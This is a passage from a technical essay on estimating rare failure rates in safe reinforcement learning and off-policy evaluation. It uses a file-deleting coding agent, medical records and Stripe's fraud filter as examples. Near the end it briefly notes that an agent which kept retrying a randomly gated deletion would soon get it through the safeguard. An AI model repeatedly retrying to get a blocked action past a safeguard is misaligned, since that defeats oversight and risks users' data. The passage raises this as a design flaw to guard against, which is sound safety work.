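A safe policy would have p below one half, where the theorems no longer apply. At p = 0.4 the walker tends to drift away from the edge, and only 1.7% of walks reach it. A batch of 100 walks contains no falls 17% of the time, and then the estimate of F is exactly zero. The true value is 0.011, and the relative standard error is 78%. But the absolute error is only about 0.009, roughly half what it was at p = 0.6. Such an estimate is almost always good enough for deciding whether F is below 0.1, but it could not be used to distinguish this policy from one that falls ten times less often.

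### A second policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to break the safety rules while the main policy keeps pursuing rewards within them. Once the program classifies more than 95% of recent situations as feasible, the second policy starts collecting half of the data, and the total amount stays the same. In a task where a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, the main policy steers around the zones, while the second takes a similar route but cuts through them.

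The estimates must describe the main policy, so the program applies importance weights to the second policy's data. To weight a situation, it takes each action that led there, divides the main policy's probability of that action by the second policy's, and multiplies the results together. If the second policy were twice as likely as the main one to take each of 20 actions, the weight would be about one in a million, and a violation at the end would hardly affect training. The method therefore limits how much the two policies can differ. Doubling that limit raised violations, averaged over eight tasks, from 0.3% to 6% of those of a standard algorithm without safety constraints. The weights are also approximate, because the program uses only the route the agent took to a situation, while an exact weight would account for every route it could have taken there.

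The experiments covered 14 simulated environments from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five training runs in each. In eight, a robot navigates among hazards, and in the other six, a walking, hopping or swimming robot has to stay under a speed limit. By the end of training, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every environment without the second policy, and were about ten times as common in most environments with it. Yang and colleagues then compared the estimated and true feasibility values of 100,000 situations in four navigation environments. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and were much more spread out without it.

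The agents trained without the second policy also kept having sudden bursts of violations late in training. In the hazard task, they spent an average of 0.61 steps per episode in violation over the last tenth of training, compared with 0.09 for agents trained with the second policy, and the two groups earned about the same reward. For a hopping robot, the averages were 2.23 without the second policy and 0.33 with it, though the five runs varied widely. In a box-pushing task, they were 0.78 and 0.44, but this difference was well within the variation between runs, and a simpler method that subtracts a penalty for each violation averaged 0.38. On the speed limit for a simulated cheetah, neither version had any violations left.

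These results are good evidence that extra violations improve the estimates, but weaker evidence for the whole cycle, in which greater safety worsens the estimates and worse estimates then reduce safety. Showing the whole cycle would require measuring the error in the estimates before and after each burst of violations within a single training run.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second policy has to run in a simulator because it causes violations on purpose. For a coding agent, that would mean running it in disposable virtual machines.

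Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, can also find violations that ordinary training misses. In *VESPA* (2026), a verifier either proves that a policy is safe or returns regions that the policy can reach and from which a violation is inevitable. Training then restarts from those regions, picking each equally often, so a tiny region that ordinary exploration might never enter gets as much practice as a large one. Verification requires a description of the environment that is precise enough to reason about, which is easier to write for a simulated robot than for a programmer's laptop.

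### Replaying old failures

Reusing past failures causes no new accidents. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, do this with a simulated four-legged robot. They train a safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous a situation or action is, to predict whether the robot will stay on its feet over the next several steps. The program stores unsafe experiences separately and takes a fixed share of every training batch from that store. Without this, they explain, the critic would be trained on mostly safe examples as the robot improved and would forget what it had learned about the robot's earlier falls. Their robot coped better with pushes and uneven ground than robots trained by two other methods. Those comparisons test the whole system, which includes a filter that corrects unsafe actions,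 so they don't show how much the stored failures contributed.

Which network is trained on the failures seems to matter. Lipton and colleagues also tried methods that replay failures to the DQN more often, and these did no better than the plain DQN. Intrinsic fear, which trains a separate network on the failures, did much better. But it also warns the agent several moves in advance, so the separate network may not be the only reason.

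Oversampling failures distorts the probabilities that a network learns. Suppose 1% of states are dangerous but they make up half of the training data. The odds of danger in the training data are then 99 times the true odds, and the network will give a state with a true risk of 1% a risk of 50%. This does little harm when the score only sets a penalty, since the designer can adjust λ. An operator who wanted to use the score as a probability would first need to convert it to odds and divide by 99.

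A store of failures can preserve what the agent has already learned, but it contains nothing about dangers the agent has yet to meet. The data can also lack actions that the agent will need for a task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) considers a critic trained on the actions of a policy whose only aim is safety. Such a policy may never pick up a bag, so the critic learns little about what happens when a robot drags one along a table. Yet the critic has to evaluate such actions once the robot is given a task.

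Another way to prevent forgetting is to stop training the critic. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy and its critics in simulation, where failures are harmless, and then freeze them. A separate policy does the exploring, and the safety policy takes over whenever the frozen critics indicate that it might soon be unable to rescue the agent. In tests with a balancing cart and a simulated drone, this greatly reduced mistakes during exploration. However, frozen critics cannot learn about a danger that the simulation left out.

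### Pessimistic safety critics

A critic that has few failures to learn from can be trained to overestimate the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) does this by supplementing ordinary learning with two adjustments, which raise the estimated risk of actions that the current policy proposes and lower it for actions already in the data. The two adjustments largely cancel out for familiar actions, so the estimated risk rises mainly for actions that the agent has seldom tried.

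Before acting, the agent checks the estimated risk of its proposed action against a threshold. If the risk is too high, it draws another action from its policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to zero, because the critic that estimates risk was inaccurate early in training. They note that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about failure only from a signal that it has failed.

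They also prove that if the permitted failure rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of experience. At that limit, an agent with a hundred times as much experience would have only ten times as many failures, so the share of its data that contains a failure would be a tenth as large.

The filter can worsen the shortage through the hot stove effect, because the designer has deliberately made the initial risk estimates too high. Suppose the filter blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%. If the critic puts the risk of a deletion at 20% when the true risk is 1%, the agent never gets to run it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' results don't suggest that the effect did much harm in their tasks, since their agents earned about as much reward as agents trained by other methods, or more. Stricter limits did slow learning,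 however.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows that overestimating risk can stop an agent from learning its task, even without a pessimistic critic. The agent had to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water. Penalties early in training led it to rate nearly every square as dangerous, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out. It avoided the water but learned nothing about the rest of the island. When its input also included each square's distance from the water, the agent explored more widely and learned to reach the goal.

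Real tasks rarely supply such a measurement, so their method trains a network to predict how many steps away the nearest failure is. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input and can learn how much caution each situation needs, whereas a filter would simply block unsafe actions. Across simulated driving, navigation and object-handling tasks, the method improved performance and reduced violations during training. It still learns from the agent's own failures, so it makes better use of scarce failure data but doesn't provide more of it.

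### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

People often recognise a dangerous action without seeing its consequences. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use this ability in ReQueST, the method they present in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A program first uses random behaviour or safe demonstrations to learn a dynamics model, which predicts how each action changes the situation. It then uses the model to invent sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model's judgements, an agent uses both models to plan its actions in the real environment.

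To make the invented sequences informative, the program includes some that several copies of the reward model rate differently and others that are unlike anything the person has labelled before. It also shows the person the behaviour that the reward model rates highest, which exposes bad behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. To collect examples of danger, it invents the behaviour that the model rates lowest. In a car racing game, this meant driving off the road as quickly as possible.

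Reddy and colleagues tested the method in a square area with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. During training the agent started next to the goal, so methods that learned from its actual movements never found the trap. In the test it started next to the trap. The reward model trained with ReQueST correctly classified 100% of the unsafe positions and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained by the other methods failed 75% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels came from a program that knew the right answers, and Reddy and colleagues designed the test as a sanity check in which inventing positions anywhere in the square should work best. A chart in Leike and Reddy's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) also shows the ReQueST agent reaching the goal only about 60% to 80% of the time.

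*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) ran a harder test with real people, using ReQueST to train an agent to collect apples on a platform with a sheer drop at its edges. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the dynamics model. People spent another 10 hours rating imagined video clips by drawing a curve to show how good or bad each moment was. Even in the best case, a conventional agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors who slipped while exploring. The ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two of the three apples on average, while the conventional agent ate all three.

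Rahtz and colleagues then removed every sequence that contained an unsafe event and retrained the models. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so it had learned to avoid falling without data from any falls. The contractors had often walked close to the edge, and people could mark imagined moments near it as bad. Rahtz and colleagues note that not every danger has such a border. When a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, for example, the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest that training with plastic cups might help, if what the robot learns carries over to porcelain ones.

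ReQueST also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe situation when they see one. A programmer who sees a proposed deletion and a list of the affected files can usually tell whether losing them would matter. But the list comes from the dynamics model, which must correctly predict what the command will do. If its training data contained no junctions, it could show only an old test folder being deleted. The programmer would approve the deletion, and the agent would follow the junction and delete live files.

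## Judging a riskier policy from a cautious policy's records

Before letting the coding agent delete files more often, its operator needs to know how much data users would lose, but the only records may come from an agent that rarely deletes anything. Reweighting such records to judge a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. A tester running simulations can choose a proposal distribution in which failures are common, but an operator with a log has only the actions the logging policy took.

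### Recording probabilities and checking coverage

The importance weights depend on the logging policy's probabilities, so the log should contain them. Because medical records don't include these probabilities, *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022), which uses the records of 14,971 intensive care patients with sepsis, has to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment.

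Software can record the probabilities directly. Li (2026) does this in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* for an agent with eleven business tools, which can read documents, close tickets and apply discounts. The system removes any action the user hasn't authorised, then takes the cheapest remaining one 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random, sometimes choosing to do nothing. The log stores the probability of every option, the choice and its result. These probabilities describe the random draw, and a language model's confidence in a command cannot replace them.

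An agent that always runs its top-ranked command gives that command a probability of 1 and every other command 0. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats this case as harder than ordinary gaps in coverage, where the logging policy still chooses some actions at random.

Because permission to use a tool does not guarantee that the log covers it, the operator can use the logged probabilities to check coverage. When Li kept three authorised tools out of the log, the evaluation program reported that it could not determine the value of policies that relied on them.

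The average weight provides a quick check on how much of the target policy's behavior the log covers. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that its expected value equals the share of the target policy's choices that the log covers. If the agent never deletes anything and the target policy would delete half the time, the average weight is about 0.5.

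Coverage is harder to define for free text, since a model may never write the same answer twice. *OTROPE* (2026) compares distances between answers in an embedding space, which represents texts numerically so that similar ones lie close together. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, the target model's answers were about as close to the nearest logged answer as to one another. In RewardBench 2, they were almost six times as far from the logged answers, and the estimates had larger errors. *OTROPE* notes that no finite sample is enough to formally verify coverage.

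### Three ways to weight the outcomes

Let rᵢ be 1 if decision i lost data and 0 if it didn't, and let wᵢ be its weight. For n decisions, the importance-weighted estimate is:

(1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ

The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of n:

Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The doubly robust estimate also uses a model that predicts the probability of failure, q(x, a), for action a in situation x. If m(x) is the average prediction over the actions that the target policy might take, the estimate is:

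(1/n) × Σ [m(xᵢ) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Suppose the log contains 10,000 decisions. The agent ran the deletion command in 1% of them and otherwise moved files to the trash, which in this example never loses data. The target policy would run the deletion command half the time. 2% of deletions go wrong, so the target policy's true failure rate is 1%.

The log would contain about 100 deletions and two failures, and each failure would have a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50. The importance-weighted estimate is then 2 × 50/10,000 = 1%, which is correct. But one more or one fewer failure would change the estimate by half a percentage point, and about 14% of such logs would contain no failures.

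The self-normalised estimate is also 1% here, since the weights add up to 10,000. If the log happened to contain 120 deletions instead of 100, dividing by the larger total would remove about half of the resulting error. It also keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, which the importance-weighted formula doesn't guarantee. *Learning from Scarce Experience* explains that self-normalising reduces variance but introduces some bias.

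Suppose the model used in the doubly robust estimate wrongly predicts that deletions fail 1% of the time. The model alone would give the target policy a failure rate of 0.5%. The two failures are each 0.99 above the prediction, and the 98 harmless deletions are each 0.01 below it. The correction is 50 × (2 × 0.99 − 98 × 0.01)/10,000 = 0.5%, which brings the estimate to 1%. With full coverage, this estimate is correct on average if either the recorded probabilities or the model's predictions are correct.

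Adding the correction can make an estimate more or less accurate than using the model alone. When Li tested policies in an environment that had changed since the model was trained, the doubly robust estimate had an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.095 for the model alone. With a simple linear model and no such change, the doubly robust estimate had the larger error, 0.027 compared with 0.014, because the model was already accurate and the weights mostly added noise.

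### Effective sample size and intervals

A few large weights can dominate an estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, this is n. In the example it is 396, so 10,000 decisions by the cautious agent are about as informative as 396 by the target policy. For estimating data loss, even 396 is too high, because the formula doesn't use the outcomes and all the failures come from the heavily weighted deletions. The log contains 100 deletions, as many as the target policy would make in 200 decisions, so for this purpose it is only about as informative as 200 decisions by the target policy.

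Some medical evaluations have far smaller effective sample sizes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for one learned policy on the records of 500 patients. One patient had a weight of 499.9 out of 500, so that patient's outcome almost entirely determined the weighted estimate. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), Rhee ruled out importance weighting for a study of 44,894 stroke patients because the effective sample size was 0.21% of that number, or about 94 patients. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* considers only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200.

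The estimate should come with an interval. In the deletion example, a count of two failures is compatible with a long-run average between 0.24 and 7.2 failures, which corresponds to a failure rate between 0.12% and 3.6% for the target policy. This calculation works because every failure has the same weight.

Li uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also handles unequal weights and requires no assumption about how common failures are. But it allows for any decision to have produced the largest weighted outcome, here 50, so its 95% margin for the 10,000 decisions is 68 percentage points either way. That is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 1%.

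### When the most likely estimate is zero

If the agent had run the command in only 0.1% of the 10,000 decisions, the log would contain about ten deletions, each with a weight of 500. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that all ten succeed, which gives an estimate of zero. There is a 17% chance of one failure, which gives an estimate of 5%, and a just under 2% chance of two or more, which gives 10% or higher. The estimator is unbiased because these estimates average to the true rate of 1%, but it would usually make the riskier policy look harmless.

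An unbiased estimator can still be wrong in the same direction for nearly everyone who uses it. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes this kind of skew in estimates of the error of machine learning models. In its small samples, most estimates were too high and a few were far too low, while in the deletion example most are too low.

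When there are no failures, the usual margin of error is zero, because it depends on how much the weighted outcomes vary and they are all zero. A calculation based on the ten deletions is much more informative. Ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 26% per deletion, with 95% confidence, so the target policy could be losing data in as many as 13% of its decisions.

The doubly robust estimate can also be zero even when its model is accurate. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 2% of deletions fail. The model then contributes 0.5 × 2% = 1% to the estimate. But the ten recorded deletions all happened to be harmless, so each outcome is 0.02 below the prediction. The correction is therefore 10 × 500 × (−0.02)/10,000 = −1%, which cancels the model's contribution and makes the estimate zero.

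Analysts often clip weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 50, a log with one failure gives an estimate of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the average estimate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Clipping also raises the share of logs that underestimate the true rate from 82% to 98%.

Clipping still reduces the root-mean-square error, the standard measure of accuracy, from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.9, because it removes the rare estimates that are far too high. But an estimator that always returned zero would also beat the unclipped version, with an error of 1.0. Someone judging whether a command is safe should therefore not choose an estimator by its mean squared error alone. Clipping lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions, which is more cautious when the outcome is a benefit such as a purchase, but makes those actions look safer when the outcome is a harm.

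Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, prove that with a cap suited to the amount of data, the error of a doubly robust estimate still shrinks to zero as data accumulate, though more slowly when extreme weights are common. That guarantee offers little assurance for a log with ten deletions. In simulations in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), every method tested for learning policies from logs, including one that clips weights, got worse as the logging policy's minimum probabilities shrank.

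### Weights multiply over a sequence

So far, each decision has had its own outcome. Often the outcome depends on a whole sequence of decisions, as when an agent runs 20 commands and the user later finds a folder missing. The weight of the sequence is then the product of the weights of its steps:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Small differences between policies compound quickly over a sequence of steps. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two commands with equal probability at every step, and the target policy chooses the first command 75% of the time. Each step's weight is either 1.5 or 0.5, with an average square of 1.25. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a sequence is this figure raised to the power of the number of steps. For 20 steps it is about 87, so 10,000 recorded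 tasks have an effective sample size of about 115. For 40 steps, their effective sample size is little more than one. If the target policy might take a step that the logging policy never takes, the weight of any sequence containing that step is undefined.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the same problem in sepsis treatment. Every four hours, doctors choose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs, for up to 20 decisions, and the outcome is whether the patient survives. If the target policy recommends a single combination at each decision, a patient's record counts only if the doctors chose the recommended combination every time. The variance of estimates that don't divide by the total weight was many orders of magnitude larger than the possible range of the true value. An estimate from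 a model varied much less but was far too optimistic. It put the learned policy's value at 70, although a policy that saved every patient would have a value of about 50.

Mehrabi and Wager's method avoids the product by weighting each situation according to how often the two policies reach it in the long run. According to Chen and colleagues, this method suits questions about long-run averages but still requires records that cover the situations the target policy would reach.

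### Actions that never appear in the log

If the log contains no deletions, a larger log from the same agent won't help identify their effect. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves for a general class of models that identifying the effect of a missing action requires either an assumption linking it to observed effects or an intervention that sometimes takes that action. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) describes two games that produce identical logs, although changing one player's action would lead to a payoff of 0.50 in one and 0.55 in the other. Any test based on the log would be wrong at least half the time in one of the games.

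The importance-weighted formula still produces a number, but Sachdeva and colleagues show that it implicitly gives every missing action an outcome of zero. This amounts to assuming that the missing actions would have sold nothing if the outcomes are sales, or that they are perfectly safe if the outcomes are failures.

In medicine, this can make withholding treatment look like a good policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so those who died have weights close to zero under this policy, and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar error in a learning algorithm. The sickest patients usually received aggressive treatment and often died anyway. The algorithm had no data on equally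 sick patients who went without it, so it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared several ways to handle actions missing from a log, using image classification and credit card data. They turned each dataset into a log that showed only the chosen action's result, and set the probability of the logging policy's least likely actions to zero. They then trained new policies on these logs and tested them on the complete data.

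Ordinary importance weighting got worse as more actions went missing. It did especially badly when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The change didn't affect which actions were best, but the formula gives missing actions a zero, which was now the best possible score. Failure counts work the same way, since zero failures is the best possible result.

Prohibiting every action missing from the log removed this bias, but the resulting policies performed poorly, probably because the ban often excluded the best action. Predicting the missing outcomes with a model worked well when the model was good, but the policies that relied on it got worse as Sachdeva and colleagues removed information from its inputs.

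They recommend limiting how often the target policy may take unlogged actions. This worked well on both datasets and needs no model. On the image data, the policies were 88.4% accurate when 43% of the actions were missing and 84.7% accurate when 81% were missing. For the coding agent, such a limit would also cap the harm. If the target policy runs unlogged commands in at most 1% of its decisions, those commands can add at most one percentage point to its failure rate, even if every one of them destroys data.

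Comparing two policies can take less information than evaluating either of them. Suppose the current agent and a proposed replacement would both run the same unlogged database command in the same 5% of tasks. The harm from that command is unknown, but it is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference. Li proves that the log can determine the difference, without further assumptions about the missing outcomes, only if both policies give each unlogged action the same probability. In experiments with public tool-use data, Li made the new policy copy the old one whenever they disagreed about an unlogged tool. The difference could then be determined in all five runs where tools were missing, but the data were still too sparse to certify an improvement. This approach doesn't help an operator who wants the agent to start deleting files, because the two policies differ on deletion.

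### Bounds on the missing outcomes

An operator can calculate the lowest and highest failure rates that the missing outcomes could produce, instead of guessing those outcomes. Economists call this partial identification. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits the target policy's result into a part that the log covers, which it estimates by weighting, and a part that the log doesn't cover, which it puts upper and lower limits on.

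Suppose the agent sometimes deletes folders that nobody has changed for at least ten days but never deletes folders changed more recently. The target policy would also delete folders last changed eight days ago, and these deletions would make up 10% of its tasks. According to the weighted records, tasks of other kinds that end in data loss would make up 0.8% of the total. The target policy's failure rate is therefore between 0.8%, if none of the new deletions cause data loss, and 10.8%, if they all do.

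These worst-case bounds assume only that a failure rate lies between 0 and 100%. They narrow considerably if similar situations have similar failure rates. Khan and colleagues assume that the rate changes by no more than L per unit of distance between two situations. The highest possible rate in an uncovered situation is then:

lowest value, over all covered situations, of (estimated rate + L × distance)

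The lowest possible rate is the highest value of the estimated rate minus L × distance. Suppose 2% of deletions fail for folders last changed ten days ago, and the uncovered folders are two days away from those.

| Largest assumed change per day of age | Possible failure rate of the new deletions | Target policy's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0–100% | 0.8–10.8% |
| 5 percentage points | 0–12% | 0.8–2.0% |
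| 1.5 percentage points | 0–5% | 0.8–1.3% |

The operator still has to add the sampling error in the covered part. The table also shows how strong an assumption the decision requires, and Khan and colleagues recommend using the method this way. An operator who can accept a 2% failure rate only needs to assume that the rate changes by at most five points per day.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on records of which news articles Yahoo showed to visitors. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the researchers could simulate a more selective logging policy and then check their results against the full data. A model that filled in the missing outcomes overestimated how often visitors would click. With L set to 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds, depending on the target policy. Between 4% and 17% of the records had gaps in coverage.

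Data can show that L is too small, but only within the covered region. In a test with biological data, the fitted model increasingly violated the limit when L was 1 or 2, and the method could no longer produce bounds. With L at 3 or more and 10,000 records, the bounds contained the true value, within a small tolerance, in at least about 97% of runs. Khan and colleagues warn that the rate may change much faster outside the covered region. For example, deleting a folder with a junction may be far more dangerous than deleting one of the same age and size without a junction. If the distance measure ignores junctions, no reasonable value of L would allow for that difference.

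A newer method, presented in Tamano's *DOLCE* (2025), uses earlier records to make up for missing coverage. The logging policy may never take an action in the current situation, but it may have taken that action in other cases that looked similar an hour earlier. The method weights records by how likely the action was given the earlier situation and uses a model for the current one. In simulations with 1,000 records and five actions, the standard estimators' errors rose sharply as more decisions lacked coverage, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less often. Tamano's method stayed accurate until coverage was very poor.

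Those simulations were designed so that the earlier situations provided coverage. On real intensive care records, all the estimators, including the standard ones, valued the target policy at about 0.95, so the test can't show which is better. The method also requires that the model's errors don't depend on the current situation once the earlier situation and the action are known. A junction that someone created ten minutes ago would violate this condition if the model didn't account for it.

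### What a log can never confirm

Even with complete coverage, the estimate can be wrong if the log omits something that affected both the choice of action and its result. Suppose the agent deletes folders only for users who say they have a backup, and the log doesn't include what they said. If deletions cause lasting data loss for 1% of users with backups and 10% of those without, the failure rate in the log will be 1%. An operator who estimates the logging probabilities from this log will predict a 1% failure rate for all users.

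Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every such factor, so someone who knows the field has to judge. Choosing the action by a random draw with recorded probabilities removes the problem, because nothing else can then influence the choice. Randomising some future decisions could also provide the missing coverage, but it can't add that coverage to an existing log.

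Rhee's stroke study shows how convincing a biased result can look. Rhee modeled long-term outcomes without importance weights, and the initial results suggested that a learned policy would improve on doctors' prescriptions (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated early, the p-value fell to 0.0002, and the result also passed a standard check for unmeasured factors. But the score measured how disabled patients were after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were when they arrived. After Rhee subtracted the part of each outcome that a model could predict from the patient's condition on arrival, most of the improvement disappeared and the p-value rose to 0.29.

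The estimate also assumes that actions will have the same effects after the policy changes. If users stop making backups after the log ends because the agent has never deleted anything, deletions will do more harm than any in the log.

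## Letting some cases through to recover missing outcomes

An operator can sometimes collect outcomes missing from a log by allowing a few of the actions that a safeguard would normally block. Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

### How refusals hide outcomes

Data with selective labels, such as a bank's loan records, include outcomes only for the cases that someone allowed to proceed. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees how people work only if it hires them. A filter that blocks a coding agent's deletion commands creates the same gap, because nobody learns which blocked commands would have been harmless.

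Some records show a misleading outcome in place of the missing one. In the data that *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) examines, the defendant failed to appear in court in only 0.01% of the cases in which a judge denied bail, typically because of an escape or a death. The others appeared because they were in jail. A program trained on these records without correction would learn that the defendants judges least wanted to release can almost always be relied on to appear.

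Lenders occasionally make loans without screening to find out how often the applicants they normally reject would default. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) analyses data from Kreditech, a German company that makes small consumer loans. In that data, Kreditech accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047. It also granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted in the usual way. If the unscored borrowers were typical of all applicants, the rejected ones would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones. The scoring was therefore useful, but Kreditech could not have measured how useful from its ordinary records, because they don't include outcomes for rejected applicants.

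### Why retraining makes a filter forget

Stripe, which processes online payments, gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, reports that when the company retrained its model a year after introducing it, the new model performed much worse. Stripe had used the same features, the same algorithm and as much data as before. Manapat says the main cause was that the old model had blocked much of the fraud the new one needed to learn from, though fraudsters do also change their methods.

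In Manapat's illustrative example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and 80,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 900,000 payments include 10,000 frauds. If Stripe blocks everything above 50, the share of fraud in its data falls from 9% to 1.1%, and the remaining fraud examples are the ones the old model failed to recognise. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan warns that models trained on such data would "forget" how to detect the missing kinds of fraud.

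Retraining on allowed cases can also make a system too strict. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a deliberately simple lending example. Every applicant would repay, but a feature has the value −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies this feature by a weight between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone whose score isn't negative. With any positive weight, the lender sees only applicants with the value +1, all of whom repay. Retraining on them raises the weight to B, whereas retraining on all applicants would lower it to 0. If B is 5, the retrained model gives applicants with the value −1 a 0.7% chance of repaying, and more data from accepted applicants would never correct this.

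### Stripe's randomised exceptions

Stripe's first solution was to allow a random 5% of the payments that it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's example, Stripe allows 5,000 of the 100,000 payments with high scores, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20 payments with high scores, so Stripe estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. The model's precision, the share of the payments it would block that are fraudulent, is therefore 80%. Its recall, the share of all fraud it would block, is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. When Stripe trains the next model, it gives each of these 5,000 payments a weight of 20 and each ordinary payment a weight of 1.

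Allowing a uniform 5% lets through too many payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe learns more from payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, so it makes the chance of an exception smaller as the score rises. A payment that scores 100 might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being allowed. For every payment, the system draws a random number and records the score, the chance of being allowed, what the model would have done and what the system did. Each outcome then gets a weight of 1 divided by the payment's chance of being allowed, which is the importance weight for a policy that allows everything.

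Manapat's small example contains these payments:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Blocked, so unknown | None |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.20 | Fraud | 5 |

The payments with known outcomes and scores above 50 have a total weight of 5 + 4 = 9, of which 5 is fraud. A policy of blocking every payment that scores above 50 therefore has an estimated precision of 5/9, or 56%. All the fraud in the table has a total weight of 6, so the policy's recall is 5/6, or 83%.

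Stripe can use the same table to judge thresholds it has never tried. Blocking everything above 62 would raise the precision to 5/5 and leave the recall at 5/6. Blocking everything above 40 would raise the recall to 6/6, with a precision of 6/10. Stripe can also score the recorded payments with new models and compare any number of them without running a separate experiment for each.

### What fewer exceptions do to the error bars

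Exceptions cost money, and Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. A smaller budget gives a wider margin of error. At the uniform 5% rate, Stripe lets through 4,000 frauds, and the 95% margin of error on the precision of 80% is about 1.1 percentage points. At 0.5%, it would let through 400 frauds and the margin would be 3.5 points. At 0.05%, the figures would be 40 frauds and 11 points. Cutting the cost by a factor of a hundred makes the margin ten times as wide, but that may still be narrow enough to show whether the filter works at all.

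Estimates become unstable when some payments have only a very small chance of being let through. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window jumped up and down because a single payment allowed with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. If one such payment proved legitimate in the example above, the estimated precision would fall from 80% to about 73% until that payment left the window.

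Manapat recommends the bootstrap for calculating error bars. The analyst draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then recalculates precision and recall. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimates are. This works well with millions of rows, but it can't reveal a kind of fraud that is missing from the exceptions.

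The rows must also be independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so Stripe should allow or block the whole checkout session, not each attempt. The operator of a coding agent would have the same problem if it randomly allowed one in twenty of the deletions it would normally block. An agent that kept retrying would soon get its deletion through, and the recorded chance of 5% would be too low. Making one random choice for the whole task would avoid this.

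### How long exceptions are worth their cost

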